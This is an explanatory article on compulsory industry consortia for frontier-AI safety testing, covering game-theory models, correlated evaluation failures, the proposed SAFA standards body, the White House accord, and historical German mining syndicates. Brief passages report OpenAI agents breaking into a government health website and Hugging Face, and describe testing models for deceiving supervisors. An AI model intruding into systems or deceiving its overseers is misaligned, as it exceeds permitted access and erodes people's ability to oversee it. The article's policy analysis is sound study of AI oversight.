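# Compulsory industry consortia for AI safety testing under public oversight

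## What a compulsory safety-testing consortium is and the case for one

A compulsory safety-testing consortium for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an association that certain AI companies must join by law to stay in business, and through which they pool the work of testing their models for dangers. People who do not represent the companies would hold some seats on its governing body, and a government agency would supervise it. No country appears to have set one up, but governments have placed comparable duties on mine owners, stockbrokers and chemical makers. As of July 2026, the AI industry and the US administration could soon converge on a regulator modelled on the stockbrokers' association, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

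The duty would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

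An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may check whether a model can plan a cyberattack, whether it misleads the people who supervise it, or whether a persistent user can talk it into answering questions it should refuse. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the possible inputs to such a system are too many to list. Testers can therefore try only a sample, so a clean result does not prove that the model is free of the problems they looked for.

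### What firms could pool

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of cooperation between developers, including sharing test designs, testing staff, computing power, results and incident reports, and jointly promising to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Test designs are probably the easiest to share. If all developers run the same evaluation, outsiders can compare the results, and the test can catch problems that one firm would have overlooked. Testing staff and computing power cost more, and smaller developers have less of both. Results are more sensitive because they show rivals what a model can do. Incident reports can warn other firms about accidents and near misses that happen after or outside formal testing. A joint pause goes well beyond testing because it limits what firms produce.

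OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent in 2025, when each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's models. The main shortcoming, as Felstead points out, is that both companies tested models already on public release, so it was too late to fix faults before anyone used them.

Incident reporting has drawn more official interest. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, a government review recommended that ministers consider mandatory reporting of such events within a time limit and explore legal protections for firms that report near misses. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the review and the legislation the Australian government announced on the same day in November 2026.

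### How it differs from its neighbours

Under the Australian plan, a new state regulator would enforce safety duties with help from the country's AI Safety Institute, and developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models. This arrangement resembles a government testing agency, which examines each firm's model or orders someone else to do so, without asking the firms to work together.

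A licensed private auditor also deals with each firm separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for this arrangement, in which outside specialists with secure access to confidential material would check developers' safety claims. Companies would no longer be "grading their own homework", and governments would not need to supply all the expertise. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*, an overview of American rules for frontier developers.

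A voluntary forum brings rivals together, but they are free to stay out or leave. The established example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a self-regulatory body can bind its members but has no power over a developer that never joined or someone who modifies an open-weight model at home.

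A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) offers two American models for AI: FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NERC, which sets reliability rules for the power grid under the federal energy regulator. An SRO mainly makes rules and disciplines its members, whereas a testing consortium mainly does shared technical work. One body could do both if the law gave it the power to make rules.

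Competition lawyers worry that a consortium could resemble a cartel, an agreement among competing firms to limit competition, for instance on price or output. Askell and colleagues distinguish the two using the example of a price war. Firms in a price war, like firms that cut safety to compete, wish they could all hold back. But customers get lower prices because the firms don't, and competition law exists partly to protect that benefit. When firms compete by cutting safety, people outside the market bear much of the harm. Developers can agree not to compete in this way and still compete on customers, prices and research. Brookings would therefore keep prices, output and business plans out of any safety cooperation.

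### Four design choices

A compulsory consortium needs a rule for who must join. The Australian government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", but Piper Alderman observes that it has not yet said which companies that covers. A narrow definition may miss a dangerous newcomer, while a broad one burdens small firms with costs that larger rivals can bear more easily. Compulsion can also be indirect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring developers to insure, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together, which would then become the industry's central safety body.

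Members may have to share anything from a common set of test questions to every result and every incident. The most extensive sharing is access to the model itself, which can range from typing in questions to inspecting the weights. Sharing more helps testers but also increases what rivals and thieves could steal.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes existing voluntary commitments as circular because developers define safety, measure themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. A consortium with only member firms on its board would repeat this on a larger scale, and established firms could write tests that newcomers find hard to pass. Public representation means board seats for consumers, workers or independent experts who don't answer to any member firm. Its effect depends on how many votes they have, who appoints them and whether they have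 their own staff.

The consortium, the supervising agency or the courts can enforce the rules. The penalty may be a fine or expulsion, and expulsion closes the firm where membership is a condition of doing business. When a model fails, a consortium that only tests would pass the result to an agency with power to block the release. If the consortium could block releases itself, it would have considerable power over its members and their competitors.

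### Why firms skip tests that they all want

Askell and colleagues describe AI safety as a collective-action problem. Developers "cooperate" if they maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety and "defect" if they let it fall below that level. They would all do better if everyone cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting, because safety work takes time and money that could go into reaching the market first.

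An invented example with two firms shows the mechanism. The figures are profits in arbitrary units, after subtracting what each firm expects to lose if a poorly tested model causes harm.

| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests fully | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 10 |
| Firm A skips | A earns 10, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If B tests, A earns 8 by testing and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 3 by testing and 5 by skipping. A therefore earns 2 more by skipping, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms skip and earn 5 each, although they would earn 8 each if both tested. Now suppose the law imposes a penalty of 3 on any firm that skips. Skipping then earns a firm 7 if its rival tests and 2 if its rival skips, which is 1 less than testing in each case. Both firms therefore test and earn 8, and neither pays the penalty.

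The penalty works only if skipped tests are detected often enough. If inspectors catch a skipped test half the time, a penalty of 3 has an expected value of 1.5. That is less than the 2 gained by skipping, so skipping is again the better choice. A penalty of 3 deters skipping only if the chance of detection is above two thirds.

The penalty must also apply to both firms. If B is in a country beyond the law's reach, it will skip testing. A still does better by testing, since it earns 3 rather than the 2 it would keep after the penalty, but B earns 10. A then has a strong incentive to lobby for repeal or to move out of the law's reach too.

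The argument also assumes particular payoffs, which may not hold. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may bring little advantage in AI, which would reduce the temptation to skip testing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the firms race. In a middle range, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and when the risk is high, only restraint can, even without government involvement. The case for compulsion is therefore stronger where most of the damage would fall on people outside the industry, whose losses the firms do not take into account. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm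 can build up capability in secret before releasing it, so the detection problem arises here too.

One firm that slows down alone may reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that binds every firm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each put half their computing power into research on stronger models, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of them slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two cut their research share only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule that binds all three lowers it to 6%. The firm that slows down alone achieves about 27% of what the common rule does.

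However, Gan's rule limits the speed of research, which a testing duty would not do. In the same model, requiring every developer to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, with no limit on speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. If safety research instead becomes more productive, the developers race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. The inputs are judgments taken from a scenario, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the direction of the effect is a fair reason to doubt that joint testing would slow the race.

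The two-firm example justifies requiring firms to test their models and penalizing those that don't, but it does not by itself justify testing together, since a regulator could just as well fine firms that skip their own tests. The case for pooling is that it spreads the cost of testing and makes skipping easier to spot, because all of a firm's rivals can see when it fails to submit a model.

### One good test or several separate ones

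Pooling can also make testing worse. In a hypothetical example, three separate tests for the same hazard each miss it 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss the hazard together 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the firms then merge their efforts into a single test that misses the hazard only 10% of the time, that test is better than any of the old ones, but it is nearly four times as likely as the three together to let the hazard through.

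The comparison rests on the unstated assumption that all three tests cover the same model, or that a firm that finds a hazard common to all the models tells the others. If each firm tests only its own model and doesn't share what it finds, each model gets one test with a 30% miss rate, and the merged test performs much better.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Engineers who study backup systems have long allowed for common causes, such as a flood that disables both the main pump and the spare. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies their method to AI auditors. In this method, a shared cause makes every test miss with probability *c*, and otherwise each test misses independently with probability *q*. The probability that all three tests miss is then *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*³. In the table below, each test still misses 30% of the time overall, and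 only the part of that 30% due to a shared cause changes.

| Probability of a shared cause | All three tests miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 20.2% |

When the shared cause produces a 10% miss rate, a third of each test's total, the three tests together do slightly worse than the single merged one. Adding more tests would not help much, because the combined miss rate cannot fall below 10%.

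Direct evidence on how much rival developers' safety evaluations have in common is hard to find, but studies of software suggest that they may miss many of the same problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from one specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. People with similar training tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on programs written by twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

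Buying models from different suppliers does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found substantial dependence among the errors of more than 350 language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This matters when testers use one AI model to grade another.

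None of this justifies relying on a single common test, because if its designers have misunderstood the hazard, every member of the consortium will share their mistake. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes a similar point about software, where a second tester adds less when it has read the first one's code, reasoning or tests. A consortium could pool money, access and results while keeping two or more test teams separate, with different methods and no access to each other's designs. If two teams each miss the hazard 10% of the time, and a third of those misses have a shared cause, both would miss it in about 3.8% of cases, for the cost of one extra team.

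## The AI industry's planned standards body and proposals for compulsory membership

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and managing their risks, supports outside safety research and gives its members a way to warn each other about threats and vulnerabilities. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

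The Forum cannot make its members follow its guidance. Thomas says that to become an SRO it would need statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Without these, the other members can do little if one weakens its own safety rules. Early in 2026 Anthropic, a founding member, dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas adds that OpenAI, also a founding member, had cut the time it spent testing models before release. Anthropic's explanation is self-serving because it blames rivals, but it fits the earlier two-firm example.

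### The plan for a federally supervised body

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework the next day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In the blueprint, OpenAI asked for a lasting American framework and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models for the government. OpenAI repeated the request in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, where it also backed Appia, a project to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check.

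The government soon went beyond voluntary review. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public only after talks and tests with the Commerce Department. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes these events. They gave developers a commercial reason to want a regulator, because a company can plan for a fixed test with a deadline more easily than for a sudden order.

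Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal on 14 July titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain is "probably only a few short years away". He told Axios that within 18 months dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could exist in open models beyond any government's control. He therefore wanted a new standards body operating before the end of the year.

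The body would resemble FINRA, the stockbrokers' association, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Developers would at first hand over their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Independent members would form a majority of the board. Hassabis had in mind winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and other experts, who would sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

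Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", it could become compulsory. Frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would then have to pass before their developers could deploy them in the United States. Developers have an obvious interest in how soon the tests are judged good enough to enforce.

Even in its compulsory stage, the plan would require a developer to submit its model but not to join an association. A foreign company could in principle pass the test without paying fees, voting for the board or sharing anything with its rivals. The plan would still pool the testing, because one body with common staff and equipment would examine every firm's model. Hassabis expected industry to pay most of the body's costs, which he thought would be substantial because it would need expensive specialists and a great deal of computing power.

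Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. A week later, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was building. But the heads of the three leading laboratories wanted different institutions, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares as follows.

| Executive | Existing body he took as a model | What the AI version would do |
|---|---|---|
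| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency could block a model's release from its first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight would begin with voluntary reviews, which could become compulsory |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage |

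All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Only Hassabis wanted the industry's own body to do most of the testing, and his proposal raised the hardest questions about independence.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. They would have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment and software, but not for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. On this view, companies can safely pool tools but should not jointly decide what counts as a pass. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations.

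The same article warns that companies can currently grant or refuse testers access one release at a time. It therefore proposes that each company commit for several years to both funding and model access, including access to models it uses only internally. Otherwise, a company that dislikes a finding could keep paying its fees but stop submitting its models. A statute could secure access more firmly than a contract by making it a condition of doing business.

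Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The same month, Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI after three months in the job, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). His departure left the government's AI testing agency without a permanent head while officials were deciding how much testing to leave to industry.

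The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. The journalist 李, citing The Information in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft also lacked enough support inside the administration. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

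### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already discussing a joint body when Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that the industry should slow down, and he proposed three steps. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which was to give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems on the same terms as employees. The other two, according to the news agency ANI, were coordination among companies on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries.

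Altman and Musk endorsed the essay. Hassabis said that the direction was right but the details needed work, and referred readers to his July proposal. Both plans include outside testing, but coordination on pace goes further because it requires competitors to agree on how fast they will develop their products. A standards body can publish a common test without such an agreement.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No major news outlet appears to have reported a launch by early December, and an aggregator's report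 of one in October remains unconfirmed.

As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out what the laboratories must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have made. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted SAFA to run its own evaluations too, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

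How closely SAFA resembles a testing consortium will depend on whether it tests models itself. If it only writes standards and certifies auditors, each developer will have to arrange its own evaluation, and the firms will miss much of what they could gain by testing together.

The promises are a weak starting point because the companies wrote them. SAFA could define them more exactly and in the same way for all companies, so that two developers who promise to test for biological risks would have to do comparable work. But SAFA would still miss any danger that none of the companies had promised to address, unless it could add duties of its own.

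The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, about becoming SAFA's chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. They had discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist, as other possible leaders. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member who also advises CAISI. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its list, and some may no longer be candidates.

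Barnes and Christiano would bring technical expertise, while Krishnan and Prabhakar would give SAFA connections in both political parties. A respected director can resign in protest but cannot block a decision without enough votes. Christiano's seat at the OpenAI Foundation shows how hard it is to find experts with no tie to a leading developer. If he kept both roles, his work for CAISI would make him an unusual link between the industry's body and the government's tester.

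The working group had also not decided SAFA's terms of membership, although SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Hassabis's July plan had covered both open-weight and closed-weight frontier models.

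Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, SAFA could bind its members by contract and perhaps withdraw a certificate from a developer or an auditor. Losing the certificate would matter only if customers, insurers or governments asked for it. A developer outside SAFA could ignore a bad result.

The July plan had a federal supervisor, a board with a majority of independent members and a way to make testing compulsory. The companies still cite FINRA as their model for SAFA, although brokers cannot opt out of FINRA and a government agency supervises it. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that founding another organisation would not necessarily solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. The three companies can fairly reply that they asked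 for government supervision first and the White House turned them down.

### A proposal for compulsory membership

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a compulsory version in April 2026, before Hassabis published his plan. Under this proposal, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join an SRO. The thresholds could combine a company's computing power use, revenue and spending on AI research. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO, turning a voluntary group into one that its members could not leave. Thomas estimates that the SRO would have perhaps a dozen members.

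The SRO would write safety rules, and the agency would approve or change them. The rules could require attempts to break a model's safeguards, a minimum period of testing before release, outside audits, publication of safety procedures, and a minimum share of revenue for safety work. Members' fees would fund the SRO, so it would not depend on annual budget votes in Congress and could offer market salaries.

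Important rules would go through public comment and review by the supervising agency within months. Minor rules would take effect at once, and the agency could suspend them afterwards. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. Thomas considers this necessary because American constitutional law limits how far the government can delegate its power to private bodies.

In Thomas's example, a developer's new model scores above a set level on the SRO's test for biological risk. The developer must then run a specified set of further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, it must add safeguards or withhold the model. A developer that releases the model anyway faces fines and suspension of the model, and in an extreme case the SRO could bar the developer from operating. If the SRO did nothing, the agency could go to court itself, provided Congress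 had given it that power.

In this example, the developer runs the tests and the SRO judges the results, so the plan compels membership without necessarily pooling the testing. Thomas would also allow the SRO to carry out audits directly or leave them to outside firms. An SRO that did the testing itself would come very close to the compulsory consortium described in the opening section. If it left testing to each member, the members would share rules and some of the cost of writing them, but each would still test alone.

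Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Thomas does not say how many independent directors there should be. With 12 member firms, they would need 13 seats for a majority, which makes a board of 25. A smaller board would mean giving up either the independent majority or a seat for every firm. Giving up guaranteed seats would be easier for large developers to accept than for small ones, which might lose theirs first.

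Thomas recognises that a dozen powerful companies could dominate such a body more easily than 3,000 brokers could. He proposes strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also argues that incumbents have less to gain from burdensome rules here than in other industries, because compliance costs little compared with the billions of dollars in computing power that a frontier model already requires.

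That argument deals with expensive rules, but a rule that is cheap to follow can still exclude a competitor. For example, a requirement that every developer be able to withdraw a model after release would cost a company with closed weights very little, but a company that publishes its weights could not comply because it cannot recall the copies. Thomas relies on public comment to expose such rules before they take effect. Yet he classes updates to testing benchmarks as minor changes that take effect immediately, and a small change to a benchmark could decide whether a competitor's model passes.

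Thomas also believes that compulsory membership would end the race to cut safety. But it would help only with cuts that the SRO can detect, as the two-firm example showed, and only among companies that the law can reach. An association of a dozen firms could at least watch each of them closely. Thomas proposes that laboratories lend staff to the committees that write audit rules. These staff would know where to look better than outsiders would, but they would expect to return to their employers afterwards.

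No bill in Congress appears to require AI companies to join an association. Thomas thinks such a bill could pass because it would give uniform rules to an industry that wants to escape a patchwork of state laws, and enforceable rules to safety advocates, who can block the preemption of those laws. The federal government has since preferred voluntary measures, so his forecast looks optimistic for now.

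### Licensed verifiers and the state laws

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers but would not create an association. As under an SRO, the expertise would be private, but it would come from outside specialist firms rather than a body of the developers themselves. The bill would not require developers to share tests or results with each other. Tam found in late 2026 that several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but that none had become law.

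California's SB 813, a state bill pending in April 2026, follows a similar approach. A state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", and an AI company that obtained verification could receive some protection from liability. Thomas objects that participation is voluntary, so a company that wants to cut back on safety can stay out. He also objects that the companies have no direct part in setting the standards even though they know the most about their models, but people worried about self-dealing would see this as a strength.

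Thomas also objects that regulatory markets, an academic proposal, would be wasteful. Under this proposal, the government creates an expert group that licenses private auditors, and a developer needs an auditor's approval before it can deploy a model. The expert group must run its own tests to know whether the auditors' results are valid, so two layers of testers do the same job. But the earlier calculation of missed hazards gives a reason to pay for some duplication.

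Another design lets developers choose among several private governing bodies that the government has certified. Members receive protection from liability, and they all lose it if one member's safety failure causes the government to withdraw the body's certificate. Each firm then has a reason to watch the others and to avoid a lax body. Thomas points out that this pressure weakens in a body with few members, and restoring it would require a minimum size. The design encourages firms to accept pooled oversight without ordering them to join, but a careful firm can lose its protection because of another member's mistake.

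States have meanwhile passed laws that deal with each developer separately. In Illinois, SB 315 will require audits. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. These laws give outsiders more information about each company but do not require the companies to test together. They also give developers a reason to prefer one federal system to several sets of state rules.

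### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models associated with xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's current term for AI. The accord includes Musk's AI business, which had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta, which SAFA expects to leave out at first.

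The companies promised four layers of checks. Internal controls would monitor models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would confirm that the controls worked, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of the company's board would review the audits and make sure managers fixed any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

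In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Officials said the group would leave managing risk mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The group is also to review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government. Rice, one of the people the laboratories discussed for SAFA, is an outside participant.

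Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their independent board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

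The accord's deadlines make it easier to check, since an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline with a lenient auditor and weak standards, because each company chooses its own auditor and supplies its own board committee, and no common tester compares the results. Apart from holding regular meetings, the companies share very little under the accord.

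The "Paris call for AI safety and security", a separate voluntary declaration, has different supporters. Canada, France and four other countries signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when something goes wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed. Each voluntary arrangement has left out at least one company that signed or helped to plan another. A legal duty to join could prevent this within one country.

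### Who should write the rules

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that they have the people, computing power and detailed knowledge that testing requires. CAISI lost its director after three months, and people in the industry doubt that it has enough staff and money. A private body can pay more than the government and start before Congress acts. If SAFA works, the government could later adopt its tests and make them compulsory, as Hassabis first proposed. Waiting for a perfect public regulator would leave each company to judge its own models.

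Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has made a complaint that expertise does not resolve. On 13 September he accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs safeguards but disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere's signature on the Paris call supports his claim that he does not object to safety rules as such.

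Gomez's objection applies even if the founders act in good faith, because the organisation that defines a frontier model also decides who must pay for tests. A broad definition burdens smaller developers most, and having to take the tests could reduce their sales. A narrow definition may exclude them from testing and so deny them a valuable credential. Hassabis told Axios that companies would see being tested as a mark of prestige, and business customers may come to prefer tested models, which could also reduce sales for the developers left out.

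The word "cartel" does not fit SAFA's reported tasks well, since they do not include agreements on price or output. It better fits Amodei's call for companies to coordinate the pace of development. A standards body could still harm competition by keeping rivals out, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has warned that safety rules could become an anti-competitive "moat" for large companies. Thomas's plan for compulsory membership would give Cohere a seat only if it crossed the threshold for joining. A developer just below the threshold would have no vote on rules that it might soon have to follow.

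Advocates of a government regulator want it, rather than the companies, to set the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes that a federal regulator set them after considering industry practice, the government's technical analysis and independent research. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the regulator could raise the standards but never lower them below a level already set. If a threat developed faster than the rules, the government could use emergency powers, and a court would promptly review its decision. The web version, *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, adds that the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

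This has a clear advantage over SAFA because the companies could advise the regulator, but a group of them could not delay a standard by withholding their votes. The ban on lowering standards would also prevent commercial pressure from gradually weakening them, although it might preserve a test that researchers later found to be misleading. The nine-year limit gives Congress an occasion to correct such mistakes, but opponents could also end the scheme then by letting it expire.

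Thomas would answer that rigid pay and hiring rules make it hard for a government agency to recruit enough experts. His own plan has the same problem, because the supervising agency needs experts who can understand the rules it approves and notice when the SRO's tests are weak. An SRO can reduce the number of experts the government needs, but an agency with none could only approve what the companies sent it. Congress would have to pay for technical staff under either plan.

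Other opponents reject the need for a common body. Huang said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity are "not grounded on science" and that making them is irresponsible. If he is right, a compulsory consortium would slow useful products and strengthen the largest developers to prevent an imaginary disaster. Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products and that no single public or private organisation should govern the industry. A decentralised system would also avoid relying on a single test.

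The state of the science partly supports their caution. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who want a standards body, concede that no settled method exists for assessing frontier models. Models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can become outdated when the developer changes the model. A law that required models to pass such tests before sale could block safe models and allow dangerous ones. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would instead certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and would describe early results as provisional.

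Huang's argument is weaker against testing for dangers that are already visible. OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so a regulator can worry about models hacking other companies without accepting predictions of human extinction. Zuckerberg's preference for individual responsibility does not solve the collective-action problem. Meta and Nvidia have accepted outside auditors under the White House accord, but each will hire its own.

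## Germany's compulsory coal and potash syndicates, 1910–1933

Cartels, a term Aidan Gomez used as an accusation, were an ordinary and lawful way to do business in Germany before the Second World War. The government sometimes forced firms into them, as it did with the mines that produced coal and potash, the mineral salts that farmers spread as fertiliser. From 1919, councils that included workers, traders and consumers sat above the mine owners' associations, so in form the German case comes close to a compulsory consortium with public representation.

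The German mining associations were syndicates that sold their members' output through one office to hold up prices. They did no joint safety work, leaving safety to the individual mines and to state inspectors. Their history is still useful here because it shows what owners, outsiders and public representatives did under compulsory membership when a great deal of money was at stake.

### How the coal syndicate worked

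Coal owners in the Ruhr, Germany's main mining district, turned to a syndicate after looser agreements had failed. *Das Rheinisch-Westfälische Kohlen-Syndikat* (Kroker, 1980) describes a slump after 1873 in which some prices fell by 60%. In the 1880s and 1890s the owners formed more than twenty associations to limit output, fix prices or sell together, many of them short-lived. In February 1893 nearly a hundred companies founded the Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate, based in Essen.

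The syndicate rested on two contracts. One set up a joint-stock company to buy and sell coal, and in the other the mine owners promised each other to sell only through that company. Each mine's quota was the most it could contribute to the syndicate's yearly sales. If customers wanted less coal than the quotas allowed in total, the members had to cut back. For example, if the syndicate could sell only 90% of the total in a year, a mine with a quota of one million tonnes would deliver 900,000.

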